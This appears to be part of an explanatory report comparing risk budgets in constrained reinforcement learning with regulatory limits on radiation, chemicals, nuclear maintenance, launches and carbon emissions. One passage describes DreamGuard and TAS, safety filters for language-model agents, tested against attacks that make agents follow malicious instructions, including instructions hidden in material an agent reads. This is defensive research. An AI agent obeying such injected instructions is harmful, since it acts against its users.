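In their experiments, Mestres and colleagues got better results by discounting the charges, but this weakens the guarantee because late violations count for less. Under their formula, a discount factor of 0.999 raises the guaranteed limit in this example from 10 to about 17 per cent. A factor of 0.99 raises it above 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Reducing the allowance for each step restores the original limit but makes the constraint more conservative.

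### A safe step can lead to an unsafe one

Keeping every step safe also requires planning ahead. A car that needs 40 metres to stop and is 30 metres from a wall has hit nothing yet, but no action can now prevent the crash. Xiong and colleagues call such states "potentially unsafe". To find them, they start with the unsafe states, add every state from which every action might lead to one already included, and repeat. Zuo and colleagues likewise count an action as safe only if its own cost is within the threshold and every possible next state has a safe continuation.

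The word "possible" makes this rule very strict, because a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching an unsafe state rules out an action just as a 50 per cent chance does. If every action carries some risk of this, no policy satisfies the rule, even though many policies might satisfy a total risk limit of 0.1 per cent.

A designer must therefore decide what the agent should do when it has no safe action. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm ignores safety costs in such states and maximises reward. The agent is meant to learn to avoid these states, but it may enter them while still learning. Li and colleagues instead make the agent minimise the worst future violation, which gives a car that can't avoid a wall a reason to brake.

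### Why an even split wastes budget

Dividing a total equally among the steps is safe but can waste most of it. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 for five steps, and each step offers one shortcut that it can take or leave:

| Step | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 |

With a limit of 2 per step, the agent can take only the two least rewarding shortcuts. It earns 2 and leaves 6 units unspent. With an anytime limit of 10, it can take the shortcuts at steps 3 and 5 and earn 18.

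An agent that takes shortcuts in order of reward per unit of cost will miss that plan. It starts with the shortcut at step 1, after which only those at steps 2 and 4 still fit, for a total reward of 14. An expected-cost limit avoids this difficulty because the agent can randomise. It takes the shortcut at step 1 every time and the one at step 3 in 80 per cent of episodes, for an average reward of 19.2 and an average cost of 10. An anytime limit forbids this because the two shortcuts together cost 11.

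The agent therefore has to compare combinations of shortcuts. Five shortcuts give 32 combinations, and 50 give more than a quadrillion. This is the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. McMahan and Zhu prove that planning under an anytime limit includes it as a special case, even with one state, two actions and known costs. The problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. With two or more separate budgets, even finding any plan that respects them all is NP-hard.

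Many practical cases are much easier. The agent needs to track only its running total, not its full history, and the difficulty depends on how many totals are possible. Point's cost is 0 or 1 per step, so its total can take only 26 values, from 0 to 25. With finely graded costs, the number of possible totals can double at every step.

McMahan and Zhu's exact method took around a minute on a problem with 15 steps. They then rounded costs down to a coarser scale, which makes many different totals equal. This version solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds and guaranteed that any overspend would be at most 10 per cent. A designer who can't accept any overspend can run it with a smaller budget, but that may greatly reduce the reward. In the table above, cutting the budget from 10 to 9 reduces the best reward from 18 to 13.

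### Dividing what is left by the steps that remain

A compromise between the two forms is the pacing rule in Tomashevskiy's driving filter, which gives each step an equal share of the slack:

$$\tau_t=\frac{d-\sum_{j<t}c_j}{T-t}.$$

The filter lowers this threshold in difficult traffic and replaces any action that exceeds it with the available action with the lowest predicted risk.

With $n$ steps left, the agent can spend at most $1/n$ of its slack, so the total can't exceed the budget. This assumes that the risk estimates are correct and that an acceptable action always exists. Tomashevskiy's theorem also requires the thresholds to add up to no more than the budget, but the rule doesn't need that condition to keep the total within budget. For example, if an agent spends nothing for 1,000 steps, its thresholds add up to about 7.5 times the budget, but it still can't overspend.

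When the filter works as intended, its formula never makes it stricter, although Tomashevskiy describes the filter as tightening as costs accumulate. If an agent spends exactly its share, the next threshold stays the same, and if it spends less, the next threshold rises. Only the traffic adjustment, or a step that costs more than its threshold, can make the filter stricter.

This is how the rule can push spending to the end, as it would for Point. At the last step, $T-t=1$, so an agent that has spent nothing may use the entire budget. Suppose the budget is a 10 per cent chance of an accident over 1,000 steps, counted by adding up the risk of each step. The threshold starts at 0.01 per cent and, if the agent takes no risk, rises to 0.1 per cent with 100 steps left, 1 per cent with ten left and 10 per cent at the last step.

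A fixed ceiling $m$ prevents this:

$$\tau_t=\min\left(m,\ \frac{d-\sum_{j<t}c_j}{T-t}\right).$$

With a ceiling of 0.05 per cent, no step can carry more than five times the even share of risk. An agent may also not be able to use all the risk it has saved. If it takes no risk for the first 900 steps, it can use at most 5 of its 10 per cent in the remaining 100. A designer who sets a ceiling judges that avoiding a large risk at the end is worth the lost reward.

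Tomashevskiy tested the filter without a ceiling. The average collision rate fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069, but in the merging task with the strongest changes in traffic, the rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198.

Tomashevskiy compares the filter only with the unfiltered policy, so a fixed threshold might have done just as well. The natural comparison would have been a fixed threshold of $d/T$ with the same traffic adjustment, because Tomashevskiy's rule starts there and can then become more permissive. The paper also doesn't report how much reward the cars lost, so it isn't clear how much slower or less useful the filter made them.

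### Checking an agent's next step against the whole budget

Designers of language-model agents face the same choice. A safety filter can check each tool call separately, but harm may come from a sequence of calls. For example, an agent might read a customer list and later email an outside address, though either action alone would be harmless. *DreamGuard* (2026) scores both the immediate danger of the next action and the risk accumulated so far, and can interrupt the agent based on either score.

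Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, use a single budget for the whole task. Their method, TAS, works as follows before each step:

1. Generate several possible outputs for the action the agent wants to take, and score the cost of each.
2. Average the worst scores, giving the highest ones the most weight.
3. Compare that average with the budget left after all earlier costs.
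4. If it is lower, let the agent continue. If it exactly equals the remaining budget, permit the step and then end the task.
5. If it is higher, reject the action and try another. After several failures, such as three, give a safe standard response and stop.

Suppose the budget is 20 units, and of 100 sampled outputs for an action, 94 would use 1 unit and the other six would use 15. The mean is 1.84, but the tail average is 15. TAS permits this action at the start and rejects it once the agent has only 8 units left. As with any limit on the total, the agent can take its most dangerous step first.

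TAS also subtracts the cost that actually occurs rather than the risk it estimated beforehand. An agent that takes the same gamble repeatedly and is lucky incurs a cost of 1 each time. After five gambles its budget has fallen from 20 to 15, which is still enough for a sixth. The total cost never exceeds 20, but the chance of at least one outcome costing 15 is about 31 per cent. That may be acceptable if a cost of 15 means extra work for someone, but not if it means publishing private records.

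Pan and colleagues tested TAS on six language models, the newest of them GPT-5.2, against attackers who tried to make the agent follow malicious instructions. Across the four larger models, the average success rate of attacks through the user's prompt fell from 76.9 per cent with no defence to 45.2 per cent with TAS. For attacks hidden in material the agent read while working, the rate fell from 48.6 to 29.7 per cent. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. A larger budget allowed more useful work but also more harmful actions.

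On the same four models, they also removed parts of the method one at a time. Replacing the tail average with an ordinary mean raised the average success rate of prompt attacks to 78.9 per cent, which supports their focus on rare, severe outcomes. Removing the budget constraint raised the average to 85.5 per cent. But attacks on each model then succeeded at least as often as with no defence, so this test probably removed the safety check itself. It doesn't show whether one shared budget works better than a separate threshold for each step. The driving experiment lacks that comparison too.

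### Matching the limit to the harm

A total limit suits harms that simply add up. Zhang and colleagues give energy consumption as an example. If ten units of energy do the same damage whether the agent uses them in one step or over ten, a per-step limit prevents useful choices without reducing the damage.

A limit on total cost is not enough when harm is worse if concentrated in one step. Suppose damage grows with the square of the cost. Five units of cost in one step then do 25 units of damage, while one unit in each of five steps does 5 in all. A designer can count damage instead of raw cost against the budget, so that the total limit caps total damage. If damage rises sharply above some level, a per-step ceiling is simpler, and a designer can combine it with a total limit, as some legal limits do. A ceiling still permits a long run of steps just below it, so if people or equipment need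 time to recover, the designer also has to limit the total over a short period.

For irreversible harms, a forbidden-state limit is the clearest choice when the agent can avoid the harm with certainty. When it can't, the designer needs a limit on the total probability of harm over the whole time people are exposed. A per-step limit alone isn't enough, because the total probability grows with every step. Spreading the risk over many steps doesn't reduce it much, since 1,000 steps that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm are nearly as dangerous as one step with a 10 per cent chance.

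A per-step ceiling is still useful here if the risk estimates may be wrong. Suppose the true risks are five times the estimates. An agent that uses its whole 10 per cent allowance in one step runs a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If it spreads the allowance over 1,000 steps, an operator who notices near misses can stop it after 100 steps, when it has run only about a 5 per cent chance of disaster.

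## How regulators limit risk over time

Rules for radiation workers limit both the total dose over several years and the dose in any one year. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, recommends a limit for workers of 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year, averaged over defined five-year periods, with no single year above 50, according to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*. The sievert is a unit of dose adjusted for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. Under these limits, a worker may receive 100 mSv over five years, for example 50 in each of two years and nothing in the other three, but can't receive all 100 in one year.

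According to the Health Physics Society's *What is the basis for the ICRP limit*, the ICRP judged that about 1,000 mSv over a working life was just tolerable, which works out at 20 mSv a year for 50 years. It set the single-year limit at 50 mSv to allow some flexibility. The result is a compromise between a flat 20 mSv every year and a five-year total that a worker could use up at once.

Under the usual model of cancer risk, the timing of a radiation dose hardly matters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian uses of nuclear material, assumed in a rule published in the Federal Register (1991) that the chance of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. The NRC's *Additional Background Materials* gives the International Commission on Radiological Protection's estimate for workers as a 4 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert. On that estimate,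 100 mSv adds about 0.4 percentage points to a worker's risk of dying of cancer, whether the worker receives it over two years or five. Other injuries, such as skin burns, occur only above a threshold, so a concentrated dose can cause them even if the same dose spread out would not. Separate yearly limits for the skin and the lens of the eye guard against these injuries.

If the five-year average is calculated over fixed blocks, a worker can receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one block and the first two years of the next. That is 200 mSv in four years, and both blocks comply. A rolling average, calculated over the five years before every date, would prevent this. Neither version limits how the dose is spread within a year, so a worker could receive the full 50 mSv in a single day.

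### An allowance that grew with age

For decades, American rules let workers save unused allowance for their whole careers. The limit on a worker's accumulated dose at age $N$ was

$$5(N-18)\ \text{rem},$$

where 1 rem is 10 mSv. The ordinary limit was 1.25 rem a quarter. An employer whose records showed that a worker was still below the lifetime figure could raise this to 3 rem a quarter, or 12 rem a year.

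The allowance grew with age, not with time spent in the job. People who first worked with radiation at 30 had 60 rem saved from years in which they had faced no occupational exposure at all. If they then received 12 rem a year, they could continue for $t$ years as long as

$$12t\le 5(12+t),$$

which gives about eight and a half years. Workers who had started at 18 and received 5 rem every year had nothing saved. The formula works like the interval risk bound that Huang and colleagues used for their truck, with a balance that grows at a steady rate, except that here a quarterly limit also restricted how fast anyone could draw on it.

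OSHA's *Maximum Permissible Dose Equivalent for Occupational Exposure* includes a 1975 table from the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an American advisory body, that lists the formula alongside two yearly limits. Employers were to plan for no more than 5 rem in a year, but the limit used to judge the year afterwards was 10 to 15 rem. Planners therefore aimed for an even rate, though a worker who received two or three times the planned maximum could still be within the limits.

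### Why the NRC dropped the formula

In February 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to abolish the formula, based on an assessment of how much it was needed. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of people who did licensed work in 1977 had received more than 5 rem. Larson (1979), in a summary for an industry association, described the replacement as a flat limit of 5 rem a year, with the limit of 3 rem a quarter left in place. The Commission also proposed the change as part of a broader effort to strengthen standards and keep doses low, according to a catalogue entry for one of its replies to letters about the proposal.

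The electrical workers' union, the IBEW, opposed the change. It argued that the formula helped to reduce total exposure, and that some of the skills needed to maintain reactors were in short supply. This is plausible if experienced workers finish faster. Suppose a practised welder can finish a repair in two hours, while two less experienced welders sharing the job would need an hour and a half each. Sharing the job cuts the highest individual dose by a quarter but raises the total dose by half. An annual limit on each worker's dose can therefore increase the total dose to the workforce.

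The rule of May 1991 removed the formula. Most commenters supported this change, saying that employers had kept doses below 5 rem for several years and so already met the new limit. The NRC reported their view but gave no reason of its own at that point. It said the revision as a whole was meant to carry out presidential guidance from 1987 and to adopt the basic system that the ICRP had recommended in 1977.

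The NRC explained why it rejected a different kind of lifetime limit, a fixed cap on a worker's total dose. The Environmental Protection Agency had proposed a cap of 100 rem in 1981 but later withdrew it. A worker receiving 5 rem a year would reach that cap after 20 years. The NRC argued that a yearly limit already restricts the lifetime total (to 235 rem from age 18 to 65), and that anyone who had used up the "dose bank" might struggle to find work with radiation again. Running out of budget could therefore end a worker's career, which is more serious than the loss of reward a robot would face.

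The NRC also removed the quarterly limit, which had existed mainly to stop workers from receiving several high doses close together. A worker can now receive 5 rem in December and another 5 in January, whereas the quarterly limit allowed at most 3 rem on each side of a boundary. The NRC saw little biological difference between receiving 10 rem and 6 rem in a short time. It wanted to match the ICRP's system and avoid penalising an employer twice for one event.

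Another deleted provision would have created the "nothing left to lose" problem for workers. The draft rule allowed those who had exceeded the yearly limit a further 1 rem a quarter so they could keep their jobs. Someone who had received 4.9 rem could receive only 0.1 more that year, while someone who had gone over 5 in the first quarter might be allowed another 4. One commenter pointed out that workers close to the limit would have a reason to exceed it deliberately. The NRC replied that the allowance might help a worker's employment but not the worker's health, and removed it from the final rule.

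The US did not adopt the ICRP's 1990 limit of 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years. The NRC saw no urgent need, because about 97 per cent of workers in four of the most exposed industries had received less than 20 mSv in 1987. Since 1991, the US rule has allowed workers to receive up to 50 mSv every year, but they can't carry any unused part of this ordinary limit into later years. A worker may therefore receive 250 mSv in five years, compared with 100 mSv under the ICRP's limit.

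### A proposal to let workers save again

The 1991 rule kept one way to exceed the yearly limit. In exceptional circumstances, an employer can plan a "special exposure" that brings a worker's dose for the year to as much as twice the limit. Over a worker's lifetime, these exposures cannot total more than five times the yearly limit. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Occupational Dose Limits*, employers must also subtract any earlier overexposure from this allowance, including doses from accidents, so an accident can reduce the special exposure a worker is allowed later.

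No employer has ever used the provision, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. The NRC suggests that the paperwork needed to establish a worker's entire exposure history deters employers. Under the easier method it now proposes, an employer would add up the worker's doses for the current year and the previous four, then subtract the total from 25 rem. The worker could receive the remainder, up to 10 rem (100 mSv) in one year.

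The table compares these rules for a 30-year-old with no earlier exposure. It leaves out special exposures.

| Rule | Most in one year | Most in a five-year period |
|---|---|---|
| ICRP | 50 mSv | 100 mSv |
| US formula, dropped in 1991 | 120 mSv | 600 mSv |
| US yearly limit since 1991 | 50 mSv | 250 mSv |
| US extension proposed in 2026 | 100 mSv | 250 mSv |

The extension would let a worker receive in one year the whole dose that the ICRP spreads over at least two. The NRC argues that yearly limits are fractions of a lifetime total, chosen because lifetime exposure is hard to measure, and do not mark a point at which harm begins. A worker who has stayed below the limit has run less risk than the limit allows, so a later dose can make up the difference. This follows from the proportional model of cancer. For injuries that occur only above a threshold dose, the NRC relies on the cap of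 twice the yearly limit, and it excludes the lens of the eye because the threshold there is uncertain. Minors and workers who have declared a pregnancy could not take part. The employer would have to approve each extension in writing beforehand and tell the worker about the expected dose and its risks.

The proposal would also loosen the limits on how quickly the public can be exposed. Today, the dose in any place open to the public must not exceed 0.02 mSv in an hour, so a person would need at least 50 hours to receive the yearly limit of 1 mSv. The NRC wants to delete the hourly limit, arguing that the yearly limit is protection enough and that receiving the entire yearly dose at once would have minimal effect on safety. In July, McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the NRC expected to finish the new rules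 within months. The rules would also remove the duty to keep doses as far below the limits as is reasonable.

### Chemicals in the air at work

Workplace limits for chemicals operate over hours and minutes instead of years. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration limits many substances by their average concentration over an eight-hour shift. If a worker breathes concentration $c_i$ for $t_i$ hours, the average is

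$$\frac{c_1t_1+c_2t_2+\dots+c_nt_n}{8}.$$

This limit is a budget for a single shift. Time in clean air can offset time in dirty air only on the same day, so a worker who breathes no benzene on Monday is not allowed a higher exposure on Tuesday.

Benzene, which can cause leukaemia, has a limit of 1 part per million (ppm) averaged over an eight-hour shift. On its own, this limit would let a worker breathe 32 ppm for 15 minutes and clean air for the rest of the shift. A second limit prevents that by capping the average over any 15 minutes at 5 ppm. At 5 ppm, a worker reaches the day's allowance in 96 minutes, so an employer who uses the full allowance must spread it over at least a fifth of the shift.

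The only limit on chlorine is a ceiling of 1 ppm, which the concentration must never exceed. Where instant measurement isn't feasible, inspectors use a 15-minute average. Chlorine irritates the lungs straight away, so clean air in the afternoon doesn't make up for breathing too much of it in the morning. But a ceiling doesn't restrict total exposure, so a worker could spend the whole shift just below it.

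The rule for carbon monoxide shows that a limit on average exposure can, by itself, allow dangerous short exposures. In general industry, the limit is 50 ppm averaged over eight hours, with no short-term limit in the table. Fifteen minutes at 1,600 ppm would therefore comply with this limit if the air were free of carbon monoxide for the rest of the shift. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health classes 1,200 ppm as immediately dangerous to life or health. An employer who exposed workers to 1,600 ppm would probably still breach the general legal duty to protect them from recognised hazards.

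### Taking safety equipment out of service

A nuclear power plant's risk budget can be a probability. Operators sometimes have to take a pump or a backup generator out of service for repair, and while it is out, an accident is more likely to damage the reactor core. A computer model of the plant estimates the core-damage frequency, the yearly rate of core-damaging accidents if the plant stayed in its current state.

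Older licences give each piece of equipment a fixed repair time. Under industry guidance that the NRC approved in 2007, a plant can instead calculate the time from its risk model. If $f_0$ is the normal core-damage frequency and $f$ is the frequency during the repair, then after a time $t$ the repair has added a probability of about

$$(f-f_0)\,t .$$

The repair may continue until this reaches 1 in 100,000 or for 30 days, whichever comes first. Operators must start taking precautions once it reaches 1 in 1,000,000. They must never choose to enter a state in which $f$ is 1 in 1,000 per year or higher. The guidance sets a corresponding pair of limits for accidents that would release a large amount of radioactivity early.

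The ceiling on $f$ controls how quickly a plant can use its allowance. Take a plant with a normal frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year:

| Frequency during the repair, per year | Time to use the allowance | Does the ceiling permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 41 days, cut to 30 | yes |
| 5 in 10,000 | 7.4 days | yes |
| just under 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 days | yes |
| 1 in 10 | 53 minutes | no |

All these repairs add at most the same probability of an accident, so a limit on the total would treat the 53-minute repair like the others. But an hour's overrun would more than double the risk added by the 53-minute repair, while increasing the risk added by the 3.7-day repair by about 1 per cent. The ceiling gives operators time to notice and correct a mistake before it uses up much of the allowance.

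The allowance resets when the equipment returns to service, so ten repairs could together add ten times the risk allowed for one. The guidance therefore requires plants to periodically add up the risk from all these repairs and compare the total with the NRC's criteria for lasting changes to a plant. This serves the same purpose as an overall account of risk across a robot's episodes.

### A new allowance for each launch

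Rules for commercial rockets restart the risk budget with each launch and set no yearly limit. Under criteria the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted in 2020, the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the general public must be no more than 1 in 10,000 per launch. The risk to any one member of the public must be no more than 1 in a million per launch. If a country made 200 launches in a year, all at the limit, the expected number of casualties would be 0.02. Someone under the flight path who faced the maximum individual risk every time would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming a casualty that year.

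Within a flight, the operator may concentrate the risk in whichever phase suits the mission. A rocket can use most of its allowance in the minute it passes near a town, provided it uses little over the ocean. Because the limit applies to expected casualties, it also allows severe accidents if they are unlikely enough. A 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one person uses as much of the allowance as a 1 in a million chance of injuring 100.

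A further requirement, on high-consequence events, treats those two cases differently. The operator must protect people outside controlled areas in every phase of flight. One way is to fit a system that can end the flight safely if the rocket goes off course. Another is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure, in any significant period of the flight, would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. Because this second test measures the harm given that the failure happens, an operator can't pass it by arguing that the failure is improbable. The test also applies to each period separately, so a safe period over the sea can't offset a dangerous one over land. As a third option, the regulator may accept that a rocket's reliability record is good enough.

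The criteria therefore limit how much risk can be concentrated in a short period according to how severe a failure would be. They would not stop an operator from putting nearly all of a flight's risk into one minute if a failure in that minute could hurt very few people.

### The German court and the carbon budget

The rules discussed so far mostly protect people from receiving too much harm at once. In 2021, Germany's highest court considered a carbon dioxide budget, where the complaint about early spending was that it leaves later people with less to use. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so warming depends mainly on total emissions, and emitting a tonne earlier does not make it much more harmful.

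Suppose a country's remaining budget equals 12 years of emissions at today's rate. If it starts cutting now, by the same amount each year, it can take 24 years to reach zero. If it waits eight years, only four years' worth is left, and it must go from today's rate to zero over the next eight. Total emissions are the same in both cases, but people in the later period have to cut three times as fast.

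The German climate act of 2019 required emissions to fall by at least 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030 and set yearly limits until then. Under the act, the government had to issue a further plan in 2025 for the years after 2030. Complainants, some of them very young, argued that these targets were too weak and would force an "emergency stop" later.

The court agreed only in part. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), it found the provisions on the targets and yearly amounts incompatible with fundamental rights insofar as they lacked enough detail about reductions from 2031 onwards. It did not find that the 55 per cent target was itself too low, that the state had failed in its duty to protect people from climate change, or that the state had violated its constitutional duty to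 protect the natural foundations of life. The court gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out in more detail how the targets would continue after 2030.

The court reasoned that every tonne of emissions allowed now limits people's freedom later, because almost everything people do still causes some emissions and the constitution requires Germany to reach climate neutrality eventually. Using much of the budget by 2030 would also leave less time to develop the technology and habits that make low emissions bearable. The court concluded that one generation may not use large parts of the budget while bearing a relatively small share of the effort if this would leave the next with drastic cuts and severe losses of freedom. Germany had to spread the burden in advance, because drastic cuts might be lawful once they became unavoidable.

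The court required a plan that reaches far enough into the future, appears early enough for people to prepare, and states when the next update will come, but it did not require equal shares. Buser (2022), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, calls the practical success rather limited, because the legislature only had to set the later path sooner, with tighter limits on leaving it to government ordinance. Parliament went further than the court had ordered, raising the target for 2030 to 65 per cent and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

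The court did not rule more strongly mainly because nobody could say exactly how large the budget was. An official advisory council had calculated a German share of the world's remaining emissions, and the permitted amounts would have used most of it by 2030. The court accepted that lawmakers must take such estimates into account, but held that they were too uncertain to serve as an exact legal test. Buser argues that with dangers this extreme, the uncertainty should have led judges to examine the law more strictly, and that they could have derived a minimum standard by dividing the global budget equally per person.

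This doubt doesn't arise for an agent in a single episode, because its designer sets the budget. The agent also bears the consequences of its own timing. If the Point robot spends its 25 hazard steps in the first minute, it has to take longer routes afterwards, and its early reward counts towards the same total. Under a carbon budget, some people gain from early emissions and different people go without later. In the earlier example where the designer discounted only reward, the best plan divided a budget of 15 into 8, 4, 2 and 1. For one agent, that split reflects a preference for earlier reward. If each step were a generation, the first would take more than half the budget and the last a fifteenth, and a higher discounted total would not justify the split to the people in the last.

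The separation is only partial in the German case. The court found violations of the rights of living complainants, who would themselves face the restrictions after 2030. Buser says the court invented a duty to respect the rights of living generations in the future. For those complainants, the case resembles an episode in which somebody else controls the early steps. People not yet born had no complaint before the court, although the constitutional article on the natural foundations of life also protects future generations.

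A carbon budget also has no final step at which the unused part becomes worthless, because whatever one generation leaves is available to the next. Once the budget is used up, every later generation has to keep its net emissions at zero.

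## Whether an allowance of risk may be used up

Under a limit on average cost, the best policy uses the whole allowance as long as more budget would bring more reward. The shadow price $\lambda$ at that policy satisfies

$$\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-d)=0, \qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

so either the price $\lambda$ is zero or the average cost equals the budget $d$ exactly. The agent leaves budget unused only when it has run out of risks that bring even a tiny reward.

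Making the agent more capable doesn't change this. Suppose better sensors reduce Point's average cost from 25 to 15 at the same penalty per hazard step. The training algorithm then lowers the penalty because the cost is below the limit, and Point starts to take shortcuts that weren't worthwhile before. If there are enough of them, its average cost climbs back to 25, and the better sensors end up increasing its reward but not its safety.

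Engineers often count using the full allowance as a success, as Pilipovsky and Tsiotras did with their simulated spacecraft. Many safety regulators would object, because they set limits at the highest risk anyone should have to bear and expect the people who create risks to stay well below them.

### Limits at the edge of the intolerable

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out this approach in 2001. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions and suggests boundaries for the yearly risk of death:

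| Region | Yearly risk of death to an individual | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | between the other two regions | reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | below about 1 in a million | usually no further action, though any reasonably practicable precaution is still a duty |

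HSE describes these figures as guidelines, to be applied with common sense. An employer who treated the upper figure as a budget could run a workforce of 1,000 with an average of one death a year. Someone who worked there for 40 years would have about a 4 per cent chance of dying on the job. In 1999–2000, the actual death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture and 1 in 21,000 in construction. These are averages, so some workers faced higher risks, but the figures support HSE's remark that the limits "rarely bite".

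Below the limit, the law still requires employers to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test comes from a Court of Appeal case of 1949, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline operators' draft summary of HSE's views, expresses this as a ratio. A precaution is not worth taking if

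$$\frac{\text{cost of the precaution}}{\text{benefit of the precaution}}>F,$$

where $F$ is a disproportion factor greater than 1.

A machine guard that cut the yearly risk of death for 100 workers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 for 20 years would prevent 0.16 deaths on average. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the benefit is £160,000 before any discounting. A guard that cost £300,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a factor of 3, the threshold is £480,000, so the employer has to fit the guard. Whether the employer can afford it makes no difference.

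HSE's evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station suggested that the factor should be up to 3 for risks to workers and from 2 to 10 for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk was. This follows the court's reasoning in *Edwards*, quoted in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost of removing it should get.

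Radiation protection works on the same principle, which it calls optimisation. Employers must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. According to ICRPaedia, dose limits are meant to prevent a risk that people would consider intolerable, and they don't give adequate protection alone. *Principles of Radiological Protection* (2013), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, states more explicitly that the limits are not permitted doses and don't mark a boundary between safety and danger. A worker who receives 19 mSv in a year, when a simple shield would have kept the dose to 5 mSv, has stayed under the recommended average of 20 mSv but hasn't had the protection that optimisation requires.

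### A budget meant to be spent

*Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running online services, takes the opposite view of failures. It treats a reliability target as "both a minimum and a maximum". A service with a target of 99.99 per cent may be down for 52.56 minutes a year, and this allowance is its error budget. Releasing new software is a common cause of failures, so developers may release freely while budget remains and must slow down or stop when it runs out.

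The case for spending the budget is that extra reliability is expensive and users may not notice it. Google's engineers report that one further improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before, partly in spare machines and partly in the time of people who could have been building something useful. Someone whose phone works 99 per cent of the time can't tell a 99.99 per cent reliable service from a 99.999 per cent one. Google judges developers on how fast they release features and operations engineers on reliability, and the budget also settles the standing dispute between them.

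Too much reliability can even cause failures. Other teams at Google came to assume that Chubby, an internal service that coordinates programs, would never go down, and their own systems broke when it did. Google's engineers now take Chubby down on purpose if it has had too few real failures in a quarter. By contrast, a nuclear plant would not expose its workers to extra radiation at the end of the year because they were still under their annual dose limit.

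The two practices differ mainly in how people chose the number. Google's engineers weigh costs and benefits before they set a target. In one of their examples, a service earns $1 million and its reliability could rise from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. The improvement would bring in about $900, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less. Beyond a target set this way, more reliability would cost more than it brings in, so it makes sense to use the allowance. HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 is the point beyond which hardly any benefit would justify the risk. Even when the risk is far below that limit, many precautions may still be worth their cost.

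Even a well-chosen budget goes out of date. If a new testing tool makes reliability easier to achieve, the best reliability target rises, but a team that keeps spending its old budget gives its users none of the improvement.

An error budget suits harms that are minor, reversible and hard to notice below some level, especially when the people who suffer them also get the benefit. Short outages mostly fit. Google's engineers measured the typical error rate of internet providers at between 0.01 and 1 per cent, and users can't distinguish a service's rarer failures from their provider's. Ray and colleagues assumed this kind of saturation point when they argued for limits on harm. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, radiation has no such point.

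Google's engineers don't apply the budget to every failure either. If a contacts app sometimes fails to show profile pictures, they fix it promptly. If it shows one user's private contacts to another, they consider it appropriate to shut down the whole service until they find the cause, even though both faults might produce the same number of errors.

### A price as well as a limit

A designer can give an agent something like the ALARP duty by keeping a price on cost even when the agent is below its limit:

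$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[C] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]\le d, \qquad \beta>0 .$$

Here $\beta$ is how much reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of cost. To follow the British test, the designer would multiply the value of avoiding that harm by a disproportion factor. If the factor should rise with the level of risk, $\beta$ can rise with $\mathbb{E}[C]$.

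Each further unit of budget brings no more reward than the one before, so the agent spends until the next unit would bring less than $\beta$ or until it reaches $d$, whichever comes first. If $\lambda_d$ is the shadow price of the limit by itself, the agent behaves as though the price of cost were the larger of $\beta$ and $\lambda_d$. The usual training algorithm needs only one change. After each batch of episodes with average cost $\hat C$, it updates the price by

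$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(\beta,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat C-d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. The ordinary version has 0 in place of $\beta$, which lets the price of harm fall to nothing. In the example of the better sensors, a price that couldn't fall would leave Point's average cost at 15.

Suppose Point works on three floors with different shortcuts. The limit is 25 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table gives the average cost and the extra reward from shortcuts for three kinds of agent:

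| Floor | Hazard steps available, with reward per step | Limit only | Price only | Price and limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered | 40 at 0.5 | cost 25, reward 12.5 | cost 40, reward 20 | cost 25, reward 12.5 |
| Ordinary | 10 at 0.5, 10 at 0.2, 10 at 0.05 | cost 25, reward 7.25 | cost 20, reward 7 | cost 20, reward 7 |
| Open | 5 at 0.5, 30 at 0.01 | cost 25, reward 2.7 | cost 5, reward 2.5 | cost 5, reward 2.5 |

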